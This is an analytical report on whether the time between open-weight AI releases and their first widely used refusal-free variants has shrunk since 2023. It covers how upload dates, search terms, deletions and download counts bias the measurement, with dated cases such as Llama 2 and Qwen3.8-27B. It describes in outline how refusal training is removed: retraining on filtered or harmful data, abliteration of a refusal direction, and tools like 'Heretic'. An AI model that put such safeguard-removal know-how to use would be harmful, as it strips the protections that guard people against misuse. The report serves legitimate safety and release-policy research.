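# Has the time between an open-weight AI release and its first refusal-free variant shrunk since 2023?

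## Open weights, refusal training and what the lag measures

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and others have published many of them, usually after training them to decline harmful requests. Other people then upload copies altered to remove the refusals. Uploaders tend to call these copies "uncensored"; "refusal-free variant" is a more neutral name, although some still refuse sometimes. The lag is the time between the release of the weights and the first refusal-free variant that more than a few people use. Whether it has shrunk since 2023 depends on what uploaders did and on which two dates are used to measure it.

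### Weights and the refusals trained into them

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access to a model. At the most restricted level, nobody outside the company can use it. At intermediate levels, outsiders can use it through an app or send it requests from their own software, and sometimes they can adjust it on the developer's servers. With an open-weight release, others can download the weights. Few developers also publish their training data and code, so "open-weight" is usually more accurate than "open source".

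Developers often publish a model in two forms, base and instruct. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a harmful question, it may continue with an answer, more questions or a forum argument, because it hasn't been trained to refuse. To make an instruct model, the developer trains the base model further on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. This stage usually includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model in both forms, and its *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection page showed about 96,300 downloads for the first instruct version and 4,700 for the base.

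Only the instruct model has refusals to remove. If base models counted as refusal-free variants, the lag would be zero whenever a developer published both models on the same day, and it would measure the developer's publishing habits.

Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects are included when someone downloads a model. A company that hosts a model can add other protections, such as filters on requests and answers, logs and account bans, but these are not part of the download. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), defines uncensoring as the removal of refusal behaviour trained into the weights, as distinct from getting past an external filter. After download, trained refusal is most of what remains of the developer's safeguards, apart from the exclusion of any dangerous material from the training data. Licence terms also come with the model,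 but *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) says of its own releases that a licence "is not a technical control".

People have removed refusal in two main ways. The first is to train the model further on conversations that contain no refusals, or on harmful material, until it complies. The second is abliteration, which suppresses refusal by editing the weights directly, without retraining. It relies on the finding that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to a particular direction in its internal activity. Some uploaders also merge an existing refusal-free variant with another model, but this requires a variant that someone has already made by retraining or abliteration.

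Neither route removes refusals without changing the model in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated versions of two models on economic decisions that the originals never refused to make, in 10,800 attempts. Any difference was therefore a side effect of the edit, which made one model less confident and the other more confident.

### Why nobody can take a release back

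The operator of a hosted model can fix a flaw in the one copy that everyone uses. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot make anyone adopt it or delete the old one. Hosting sites can remove files, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but removal does little to stop someone who already has a copy or knows where to find another.

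The same goes for the refusal-free variants. 10a Labs distinguishes producers, the accounts that make variants, from redistributors, which repackage other people's variants, mostly as quantized copies (compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware). Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for every original variant on Hugging Face (the Hub), the main public site for model files. Taking down a producer's page leaves those copies online. Once a variant has been widely copied, it is in practice permanently available, which is why the date of the first such variant is worth knowing.

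### The start date

The definition is a subtraction:

lag = date of the first widely used refusal-free variant − date the weights became publicly available

Both dates used to calculate the lag are open to interpretation. The start could be the announcement, the first hosted access or the publication of the weights, and these can be far apart. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a theoretical study of release policy, compares five cases. In one, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later. In three others, Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the weights came out on the day of the announcement.

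Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, falls in between. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced it on 16 July 2026, with hosted access available at once and the full weights promised by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until the weights were released. Two days before the deadline, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page showed a countdown and 230 people waiting, but no weights. The weights, totalling 1.56 terabytes, arrived on 27 July, as the programmer Willison recorded that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

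A refusal-free variant uploaded on 30 July would have had a lag of 14 days counted from the announcement, but only three counted from the release of the weights. The announcement date is also disputed. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* puts the unveiling on 17 July, which would shorten the first lag to 13 days. A one-day difference matters much more when lags run to days than when they run to months.

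The lag should be measured from the day the weights become public, because before then an outsider has nothing to retrain or edit. If it were measured from the announcement, it would grow whenever more developers announced first and published later, even if uploaders worked just as fast. "Publicly available" has to mean available to anyone, because some outsiders probably had K3's weights early. Moonshot was working with hosting companies before the release, and Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on the day the weights came out.

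Commey proposes recording four milestones separately for each release: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability and what the paper calls actor-specific deployment, the point at which a given kind of user can actually run the model. The last milestone complicates any single lag figure because it differs between users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for K3, so a hobbyist with one graphics card could download the weights on 27 July but not run them. Part of a long lag for a very large model may therefore come from waiting for hardware or a smaller copy, rather than from the refusal training. Commey acknowledges that five hand-picked releases cannot show how common each pattern is, but they do show that recording only one "release date" loses information.

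### The end date

There are three candidates for the end of the lag.

The first upload labelled uncensored is the easiest milestone to find but the weakest evidence of a refusal-free variant, because a model with that label may still refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) tested a sample of models it had classed as uncensored and found that they answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for ordinary models. The first upload may also be a broken file that nobody opened.

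The first variant shown to work is closer to what a developer worries about, but identifying it requires testing, and only some variants are tested. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* studied ten models, nine of which already had refusal-free variants published by other people. The study tested published variants for five of those nine. If the lag ended only with a variant shown to work, the other four models would have no end date, even though their variants may work. Testing also tends to come long after uploading, so the sensible end date is the day the successful variant was uploaded, not the day it was tested.

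The study's author found no public third-party abliteration of the tenth model, OLMo-2-32B. Statisticians call this case right-censored because observation ended before the event occurred, so the lag is known only to exceed the time observed. (The author then published five variants of OLMo-2-32B, which ended the lag if researchers' uploads count.) Dropping such cases makes lags look shorter than they are, especially for recent models. A model released a month ago can contribute a lag of at most a month, or no lag at all, so completed lags will tend to be shorter for more recent releases even if nothing has changed.

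The third candidate, the first widely used variant, fits the question best, because a variant that thousands of people can find and run does more to undo a safeguard than one that nobody uses. A workable threshold for wide use is 1,000 downloads on the Hub within 30 days of upload, counting quantized copies of the variant along with the original. The lag then ends on the upload date of the first variant to meet that threshold. The date of the thousandth download would be a more literal endpoint, but hardly anyone keeps the daily records needed to find it. Where no download record survives, only the first upload can be dated, and a table of lags should label that date as a first upload.

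The 30-day period is partly justified because it gives old and new variants the same time to find users, and because the Hub's standard download figure covers the last 30 days, as a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics* explains. The all-time total would favour older variants. It is also not entirely stable. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reports totals that fell from one day to the next.

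The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, because no obvious number of downloads separates the models people use from those they ignore. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how people use open models, counts altered models with more than five lifetime downloads, a threshold that filters out junk but doesn't indicate wide use. At the other extreme, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 2,875 of the 1.88 million models on the Hub accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

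Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files counts, so someone who copies a whole repository of compressed files can be counted several times. Lambert and Brand add that bots and automated software tests inflate the totals, particularly for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download. People also get models from other sources. Of the 1,643 applications built on uncensored models that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

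The 1,000-download threshold is much harder for a large model's variant to pass than for a small one's, which directly affects any claim about a trend. By Lambert and Brand's count, six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, an average of about 5.5 million each. A variant of one of these would need only about 0.02% of that average to qualify, while a variant of Kimi K2's first instruct version would need about 1% of that model's downloads.

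The other fault is that a fixed download threshold gets easier to reach as the Hub grows. Lambert and Brand's cumulative download total for the main open models rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. An early, mediocre variant that would have missed the threshold in 2024 may therefore pass it in 2026, shortening the measured lag even if nobody works faster. A relative threshold, such as 1% of the original model's downloads over the same 30 days, would help check for this. If the lag shrank under the fixed threshold but not under the relative one, the decline would probably reflect the growth of the Hub.

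### What depends on the lag

The lag is most directly useful for deciding how much to rely on refusal training when publishing a model. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip a safeguard themselves, and that its value lies in deterring opportunistic users, who would not take the trouble. In Commey's model, that deterrence lasts indefinitely. A widely used refusal-free variant weakens the assumption, because opportunistic users then only have to find the right file.

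A small extension of the model estimates how much the lag could matter. It assumes, pessimistically, that deterrence ends altogether when the variant arrives. If L is the lag in years and ρ is the annual rate at which the model discounts the future, the share of the safeguard's deterrent value that survives is 1 − e^(−ρL). At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.35, a lag of one week preserves about 0.7% of the value, 90 days about 8% and a full year about 30%. The true shares are surely higher, because many casual users never look for a variant. Still, on these numbers, extending the lag from three days to three weeks would barely change the total, and the lag would have to last many months before refusal training preserved much of its deterrent value.

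If the lag is short, a developer has to evaluate the model without its refusals before releasing it. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss. According to Bengio and colleagues, it trained versions of the model for harmful use and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. The lag also determines how long a hosting site has to act before redistributors multiply the copies, and it limits what a later review can achieve. Commey wants the observed removal of safeguards to trigger a review of the release decision before the next generation of models, but that review would come too late to withdraw the model already released.

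## How dates are established from upload records, names and deleted repositories

Each model on the Hub sits in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of changes to its files. That history doesn't record when a working refusal-free variant became public, so researchers have to infer this from other dates. Their estimate depends on which dates survive and which one they use.

### The dates a repository carries

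The creation date is the easiest to retrieve. Hugging Face defines it as the date someone created the repository on the Hub, which may not be when the files were uploaded or when the repository became public. The site began storing creation dates at 23:29 UTC on 2 March 2022, so none is earlier than that. In a July 2026 snapshot of model records that a user shared through Hugging Face, the earliest creation date is that same minute, but the earliest last-modified date is 11 December 2020, so the creation dates of the oldest models are only placeholders.

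The Hub started recording dates on 2 March 2022, so models uploaded earlier carry that date. This doesn't distort the lags that matter here, which start in 2023, but it has distorted other histories. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* dates the first 36 uncensored models on the Hub to that day, including GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which the research group EleutherAI had published in 2021.

The commit history usually gives a better date, because the first commit (a saved set of changes) that contains weights shows when there was something to download. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND study, used a similar method on more than 5,000 models. The leaderboard that supplied the models' test scores recorded the date of each test but not the date of the model, so Puri used a program to find the first commit in each repository that added a configuration file, a short description of the model's structure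 that normally arrives with the weights. Puri checked the dates for the Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models by hand against public announcements and found them consistent.

Puri points out that the method fails when a developer puts an improved model into an old repository, because the improved model inherits the old date. Puri expects this to be rare, since a laboratory that pays for a substantial revision will probably release it as a separate model. Hobbyists have less reason to release revisions separately, because a failed attempt at removing refusals costs little and the obvious place to upload a second attempt is the page people have already found. The first commit would then give the date of the failed variant instead of the working one.

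Many variants also lack the configuration file that Puri relied on. Of the 11,598 models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* classed as uncensored, only 5,294 (46%) had one. For the others, a researcher has to look for the weight files instead. Dates can also be wrong if an uploader copies a developer's repository along with its past commits and then replaces the weights, because the first commit will be older than the variant, and perhaps older than the public release.

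The last-modified date is the date of the latest commit. Even correcting a typo in the description changes it, so it is weak evidence of when a variant first appeared. It does give the latest date on which the weights now in the repository could have been uploaded.

The declared parent, the model from which the uploader says the variant was made, determines the release date from which the time is measured. It also reveals impossible dates, because a variant cannot predate its parent. Declaring a parent is optional, however. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs survey, could not establish the original model for 6.3% of its entries, mostly repackaged copies of models with invented names. The parent of a quantized (compressed) copy is the variant itself, so if the variant's own page is gone, the copy's upload date still shows that the variant existed by then.

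An archived page, a forum post or a complaint about a broken file also shows that a variant existed by a certain day. The largest redistributor on the Hub takes public requests for models to repackage, and 10a Labs counted about 3,000 discussions there. A dated request that names a variant is good evidence that someone had already published it. A maintenance script can also leave a trace. In *store 'downloads' and 'created_at' fields as well*, clefourrier and gblazex changed a script that updates the files of a model leaderboard. The script marks models that are no longer on the Hub but keeps their entries.

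Together these records give a range of possible dates for the variant. The earliest is the public release of the weights, unless someone had early access, and the latest is the date of the first copy of the variant or the first post or archived page that mentions it. The creation date and commit history help narrow the range, provided the uploader did nothing unusual.

Uploaders may prepare a repository in private and make it public later. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) collected the Hub's records for 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models. The fields the study lists include the creation time, the last-modified time and whether the repository is private, but not when a private repository became public. The table shows how four common actions probably affect each date.

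| What the uploader does | Creation date | First commit with weights | Last-modified date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the repository in private, then opens it | Too early | Too early if the weights were already there | Can be close, until the next edit |
| Renames the repository | Unchanged, so it may predate the current name | Unchanged | Little or no change |
| Replaces the weights in the same repository | Too early for the new version | Too early for the new version | Moves to the replacement or later |
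| Deletes the repository and uploads it again | Too late | Too late, unless the old history came along | Too late |

Most of these errors make a variant look older than it is, and so make the lag look shorter. Deleting and re-uploading a variant makes it look newer and the lag longer. The developer's own repository can also give a wrong date. Kimi K3's page was public, with a countdown, before it held any weights, so using its creation date would put the release too early.

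### Working through Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026, shows how much the choice of record can matter. Its start date is secure because Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the model, gives 14 August on its own page, and two sources with no stake in the lag agree. Willison (2026) wrote in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* on Sunday 16 August that the model had been Friday's big release. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) also reports that the weights reached the Hub and ModelScope, a Chinese model-hosting site, that Friday.

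The end date is much less certain. One variant's repository reportedly dates from 12 August. EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) describes a second variant, which an independent uploader published on 15 August, and a compressed version from 16 August.

| Record taken as the end date | Date | Lag from 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of one variant's repository | 12 August | −2 days |
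| Publication of another variant | 15 August | 1 day |
| Publication of a compressed version | 16 August | 2 days |

A creation date shows only when somebody created the repository, so a lag of minus two days is weak evidence that somebody removed the model's refusals before its public release. A leak is possible, since hosting companies sometimes receive weights early and one of them could pass the files on.

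Time zones explain some of the confusion over these release dates, but they can move a date by only one day, and the repository is two days early. Qwen dates the weights of the larger Qwen3.8 model to 12 August, while Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) dates them to 13 August. The agency's story has a timestamp of 00:22 on the 13th. If that is Chinese time, it was still the afternoon of the 12th in UTC, and both dates are right. EnGenious puts the 27B model's release at 15:00 UTC, or 23:00 in Beijing, so an hour later its date would also have differed between the two time zones.

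The most plausible explanation is that the uploader created the repository in advance. According to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026), Alibaba announced on 3 August that the 27B weights were coming, so anyone could have created a page with the right name from then on. The 12 August date also fits, because the larger model came out that day and an uploader might have set up pages for the whole series, or created a page for the larger model and renamed it later. Alternatively, the site reporting the date may have taken it from a copied commit history rather than from the creation field.

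The time of the first commit with weights would probably settle the matter. If it was after 15:00 UTC on 14 August, the lag is not negative. If it was earlier, someone would still need to check that the files were an altered Qwen3.8-27B. The minus-two-day figure should stay out of any average until someone establishes this. It also has the weakest support of the three figures, since neither the developer nor the press coverage of the release confirms it.

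The date of 15 August is better supported, though still not confirmed by the Hub's own history. EnGenious sells audits of AI systems and has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail quickly. It also gives inconsistent dates for the removal of refusals, two days after release in its article's introduction but one day after in the timeline. The timeline includes a safety test by the uploader dated 15 August, which favours the earlier date. A 2026 listing by Featherless, a company that hosts models, gives the same publication date for a variant with a different name. This doesn't confirm the date of the variant EnGenious describes, but it makes it likely that at least one variant was public by the end of Saturday 15 August.

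Whether the lag ended then depends on how much people used the first build. EnGenious reports 4,285 downloads of it by 17 August, so the build passed the 1,000-download threshold within about two days. It also had 257 "likes", which users give from their accounts, while fewer than 1% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had more than 100. Qwen3.8-27B therefore has a lag of one day on the best available evidence. The compressed copy of 16 August adds to the variant's downloads but doesn't change the date.

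A lag of "one day" is still a rough figure. If a model was released at 15:00 UTC on the 14th and a variant was published on the 15th UTC, the lag was between 9 and 33 hours. That range would matter little for a lag of three months. For one this short, it makes a comparison between one day and two almost meaningless, and a claim that uploaders have become a day faster would need timestamps precise to the hour.

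EnGenious also mentions a set of prompts that somebody was distributing to get around the model's refusals. The prompts don't belong in the timeline because they leave the weights unchanged.

### Three ways of searching for variants

The steps above can date a repository only after someone has found it. The measured lag will be too long if the search misses the earliest variant, and may be too short if it mistakes an ordinary model for a variant. Three studies have searched the Hub on a large scale, but they differ in what they searched for.

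Sokhansanj searched repository names, tags and descriptions for 18 words and stems, including "uncensored", "abliterat", "unfilter", "jailbreak" and "unalign". The list also includes "roleplay", which matches many models made for interactive fiction, whether or not anyone has altered their refusals. Sokhansanj then removed other kinds of model, such as image generators and classifiers, leaving 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. The program stored each term's results separately, so another researcher could drop "roleplay" and see what remains.

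10a Labs searched more broadly, using 43 terms that strongly suggest a model's refusals were removed and 12 that suggest it only in context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also collected everything published by 15 prolific producers, to include their variants regardless of name. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3% as false positives.

The 30.3% is the share of search results that the classifier rejected. It shows how much irrelevant material a keyword search brings in, not the error rate of the finished dataset. Nobody knows how many irrelevant repositories the classifier wrongly accepted. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human ones, and it measured neither precision (the share of accepted repositories that really are variants) nor recall (the share of real variants that it accepted).

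The lag for each release depends on a single repository, the earliest one identified as a refusal-free variant. If that repository is actually a harmless adaptation with a misleading description, the lag is wrong, however accurate the rest of the dataset is. An error rate of a few per cent would hardly matter in a count of thousands of models, but to measure the lag, someone has to open the first few candidates for each release and check them.

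*Consiglieres in the Shadow* instead uses ancestry to identify uncensored models. It represents models and datasets as points in a network and links any two where one derives from the other, for example because someone retrained a model on a particular dataset or merged two models. It starts with 1,218 models labelled uncensored, 1,218 labelled censored and 171 labelled datasets. A neural network then learns to classify each remaining point from its own description and those of its neighbours. It can therefore classify a model as uncensored even when the model's page doesn't mention refusals, for example if the page lists an uncensored parent and a dataset of harmful conversations.

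In tests on the labelled models, this method had precision and recall of about 98.9%. Keyword matching had 82.6% precision and 74.2% recall, and a language model that read each description on its own scored in between. For every method, recall is almost identical to overall accuracy, which suggests that the recall figures average over both classes. The 74.2% therefore doesn't mean that keywords miss a quarter of all uncensored models.

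There are two reasons to discount the 98.9%. Most of the uncensored examples were models whose pages already had an "uncensored" tag, and the rest came from a directory of such models, while the censored examples came from companies and other official organisations. Telling a hobbyist's self-declared variant from a company's official release is easier than spotting a variant that nobody has labelled. Also, keyword searches for 15 terms supplied 15,732 of the 17,104 candidates the network classified, so a variant with an unusual name and no tags might never have reached it.

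The definition of "uncensored" affects the measured lag more than the algorithm does. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts any model that lacks proper safeguards as uncensored, whoever made it and whether or not it ever had them. Mistral-7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, tops the study's list with almost 20 million downloads. By this definition its lag was zero, although nobody had removed anything from it.

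Two of Mistral AI's official instruct models also appear near the top of the list. Together, the three Mistral models had 42.5 million downloads, almost as many as the 43.1 million for all 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's dataset, which was collected about two months later. The two studies' totals are therefore not comparable measures of demand for removed refusals, because one includes so many downloads of ordinary models.

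The 10a Labs definition, which requires that someone intentionally changed the model's safety behaviour, is the right one for measuring a lag. However, its data begin in January 2024, so evidence for 2023, the baseline for any claim of a decline, has to come from the other two datasets or from searches for individual releases. All three studies also concentrate on the Hub. If a model's first variant appeared on ModelScope or as a direct download, the date taken from the Hub will be later than the true one.

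### From "uncensored" to "heretic"

Keyword searches depend on the words uploaders choose, and those words have changed. In 2023 the usual label was "uncensored", which could describe the result of any method. "Abliterated" arrived in 2024 with the method of the same name. "Heretic" is the name of an automated tool for removing refusals. 10a Labs found the first models made with it in November 2025, when they accounted for more than half of that month's new variants.

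The new labels have not replaced the old ones. Of the two Qwen3.8-27B variants from 15 August 2026, one had "uncensored" in its name and the other "abliterated". The labels also do not reliably identify a method. According to Featherless, the maker of the "abliterated" variant had retrained the model to comply, rather than editing the weights as the word implies. 10a Labs found no indication of any technique in the records of 21% of original variants. Other producers use brand names, such as Dolphin, that contain none of these labels.

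The choice of search term can create a false trend. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, before abliteration existed, so a search for its first "abliterated" copy would show a lag of many months, even if people had been using "uncensored" versions within days. The same search might show a lag of one day for a model from 2026. The lag would appear to collapse because the term is newer than Llama 2.

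An outdated list of search terms has the opposite effect, making recent lags look too long. Sokhansanj's terms don't include "heretic", which wasn't a mistake because the study stopped collecting data in September 2025. But Sokhansanj designed the program to be run again, and with the same list it would now miss any variant whose name, tags and description use "heretic" and none of the listed terms. Applying every term, old and new, to every release and also searching by declared parent would correct this.

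Labels also affect how far a variant spreads. 10a Labs found that Triangle104, a major redistributor, selected models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. Variants labeled with those words were therefore more likely to gain compressed copies and, through them, the downloads that count as wide use.

### Deleted repositories

Triangle104 is also the clearest example of lost records. When 10a Labs collected its data, the account had 936 compressed copies of refusal-free variants, 11% of all the compressed copies in the survey. The profile and its models have since disappeared from the Hub, although copies of the models survive elsewhere. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the pages.

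Hugging Face has removed some models under its content policy, but not systematically. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the site acts on user reports rather than screening uploads. Only 16.5% of the models the paper classed as uncensored had the Hub's warning that they were not suitable for all audiences. Which variants disappear therefore depends partly on user complaints. A notorious early variant may be more likely to attract complaints than an obscure later one, and the lag is measured to the first variant.

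Deleting a variant can lengthen the measured lag but cannot shorten it. If a model's first variant came out after three days and its second after ten, deleting the first raises the measured lag from three days to ten, while deleting the second has no effect. This is a form of survivorship bias, because only the surviving variants can be studied.

Deleted variants can create a false trend because older variants have had longer to disappear. Those from 2023 have had more than three years, and those from late 2026 only weeks. Suppose every model gets variants on days 3, 10 and 30 after its release, and each variant has a 40% chance of having disappeared by now if the model is old, but 5% if it is new. Among models with at least one surviving variant, the average time from release to the earliest surviving variant would be 7.6 days for old models and 3.4 for new ones. The lag would appear to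 have more than halved, even though uploaders were equally fast in both periods.

Those percentages are invented, but the real ones could be measured. Sokhansanj published the study's data, so anyone could check which of the repositories from September 2025 still exist and whether the older ones have disappeared more often. The snapshot from July 2026 would allow a second comparison. Until someone measures the loss, a modest decline in lags since 2023 could be an artefact of deletion. Deletion would be a less plausible explanation for a fall from months to a day, particularly for popular models, because copies of their early variants and forum posts about them tend to survive.

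Deleting a compressed copy made by a redistributor such as Triangle104 leaves the original variant in place but removes the copy's download count. A variant from 2024 that reached 1,000 downloads only with the help of its copies may now seem to have fallen short. The lag would then be measured to a later variant whose copies are still online, even though the first variant's own page still shows its correct date.

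Recent models have not yet had time to show a long lag, and this right-censoring, like deletion, exaggerates any shrinkage in the trend. Placeholder repositories partly offset the two biases when they make old variants look too early, but they are just as likely to affect new ones. The safest way to build a table of dated releases is to look elsewhere for traces of every old variant before accepting the earliest surviving page as the first.

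### What download counts can establish

The threshold for wide use depends on how many downloads a variant had in its first 30 days. This number is easy to find for recent variants but usually not for old ones because, as Sokhansanj notes, the Hub publishes only the total for the last month and the total for all time. Neither gives the first-month count for a variant uploaded in 2023.

The all-time total can still rule out some variants, since one with 600 downloads in three years almost certainly never had 1,000 in a month. But it can't show when a variant with 50,000 downloads passed that threshold, which may have happened in its first week or only after a year. Someone who saved the all-time figure on two dates could subtract one from the other to estimate the downloads in between. However, a reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*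 recommends treating the occasional falls in that figure as revisions to the counter, so a rise might be partly a revision too.

By default, Hugging Face counts requests for a repository's configuration file as downloads, including requests that only ask for information about the file. A program that checks for a new version each time it starts can therefore add to the total without downloading the weights again. A user who downloads the model to a newly rented cloud machine every day also adds one download each time.

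Sokhansanj could not obtain download counts for 837 of the 8,608 repositories, or 9.7%. Treating the missing counts as zero would remove variants that may have been popular.

The figures for compressed copies deserve particular caution. Sokhansanj found signs of compression in 47.5% of repositories, but these accounted for only 10.1% of tracked downloads. That share is surprisingly low if most people run variants on ordinary computers, though this may be partly because they get their copies from other services. The Hub also counts downloads per repository, so when one repository offers a variant at several levels of compression, the total doesn't show which version people chose.

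In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts had 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. A variant from an established account, or one that a large account redistributes, can pass 1,000 downloads quickly because people already follow the account. An equally effective variant from a newcomer may take weeks to be noticed. The measured lag for a model therefore depends partly on whether one of these accounts published or redistributed a variant of it.

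Despite these faults, download counts can still distinguish high counts from borderline ones. The Qwen3.8-27B variant's reported 4,285 downloads in about two days would clear the threshold even if three-quarters of them were automated. A variant with 1,100 downloads after 30 days would fall below the threshold under the same assumption, so its lag should be listed with a note that wide use is uncertain.

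## Dated releases from 2023 and 2024

A popular refusal-free chat version of Llama 2 appeared within about two days of the model's release in July 2023, so uploaders were quick from early on, at least with small models. But its maker had started from Llama 2's base model, which had no refusals to remove, and other early producers worked in much the same way. The 2023 lags therefore mostly reflect how long it took to train a chat model, and they provide little evidence of how long a developer's refusal training survived.

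| Release | Weights public | First upload found | First widely used variant | Method, and what the lag measures | Lag | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 30 March 2023 or soon after | 14 April 2023 | Open | Retraining on filtered data: training a chat model | At most 15 days | End firm, start uncertain |
| WizardLM-7B | Probably April 2023 | By 5 May 2023 | Open | Retraining on filtered data: training a chat model | Probably under 5 weeks | Range only |
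| Llama 2 7B | 18 July 2023 | 19 July 2023 | Probably 20 July 2023 | Retraining: tuning a base model (first upload's parent unclear) | 1 day to first upload, 2 to wide use | Start firm, end dates from a hosting company |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 July 2023 | Open | Open | Retraining: probably tuning a base model | About 7 days or more, for one variant | Inferred from training time |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 December 2023 | 14 December 2023 | Probably the same variant | Retraining: tuning a base model | 6 days | Both dates well supported |
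| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Open | Open | Both methods in use: depends on the variant | Open | Month of release only |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Month of release only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Month of release only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Month of release only |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Month of release only |

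Wide use of the 2023 releases is at best probable, because first-month download counts are unavailable. The evidence for it is later download totals and who was promoting a variant at the time.

### Tuning a base model and stripping an instruct model

In *Uncensored Models*, the engineer Hartford traced the refusals of the first chat models derived from Meta's LLaMA to their training data. Developers had trained LLaMA, a base model, on questions with answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned when to refuse and how to word their refusals.

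Hartford and others made refusal-free variants by deleting refusals from the training data and training LLaMA again. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, Willison found that filtering had removed 15,026 of the 70,000 examples, or 21%, from the data for WizardLM. The filtering targeted moralising as well as outright refusals.

The refusal-free variant of WizardLM is a separate model trained from the same base on most of the same data, rather than an altered copy. Its maker could have started before WizardLM's weights were public, because the training required the data and the base model but not those weights. For models like this, a very short or even negative lag between the two releases would not suggest a leak.

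Meta published Llama 2 as a base model and a chat model trained to refuse. The maker of the most popular refusal-free variant trained the base model, rather than the chat model, on unfiltered conversations. Ollama's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023) compared this variant with the "censored" Llama 2 as though one had been made from the other. The comparison is fair for users, since both are chat models of the same size and only one has refusal training. But it doesn't show developers how long refusal training lasts, because nobody had tried to remove any to make the variant.

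Somebody could probably have removed the chat model's refusals just as quickly, at least in a laboratory. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites an experiment in which about an hour of retraining on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected. That hour doesn't include the time the researchers spent devising the method, so a hobbyist in July 2023 would have needed longer. The popularity of tuned base models that summer is only weak evidence that the chat model's refusals were hard to remove, because the base model was available and hobbyists already had filtered data to train it on.

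If tuned base models count as refusal-free variants, the baseline lag for 2023 is days, or at most a few weeks. There is no dated baseline for that year if only instruct models with their refusals removed count. Neither definition supports the idea that lags started at several months. The sample is tiny, though, and consists of famous releases, which are the most likely to attract a fast variant.

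### The 2023 releases

The academic group LMSYS announced Vicuna-13B on 30 March 2023. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes the weights as public but doesn't date their upload. The earliest unfiltered version found is a 7-billion-parameter model that Featherless' *vicuna-7b* (2023) lists under 5 April, six days after the announcement of the 13-billion-parameter model. For the 13B size, Hugging Face's *vicuna-13b-free* (2023) shows the first commit and the first model files on 14 April, at most 15 days after the weights became public. The uploader replaced the files on 29 April and added a newly trained version on 3 May. The date of the first upload is firm, but a note in *vicuna-13b-free* warned that intermediate releases might still show censorship, so the 14 April model may still have refused requests.

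WizardLM-7B has a less certain start date. OSAI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, links it to a preprint from April 2023. It also notes that the developers released the weights as a set of differences from LLaMA, which users had to combine with Meta's weights. The refusal-free version almost certainly existed by 5 May, when the redistributor TheBloke opened a repository for a compressed copy, according to Hugging Face's *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GGML* (2023). If the original weights came out in April, the lag was under five weeks and may have been much shorter. Hartford put the main training run at perhaps 26 hours and had adapted filtering software that someone else wrote for Vicuna, so hobbyists were already saving time in the first months by reusing one another's work.

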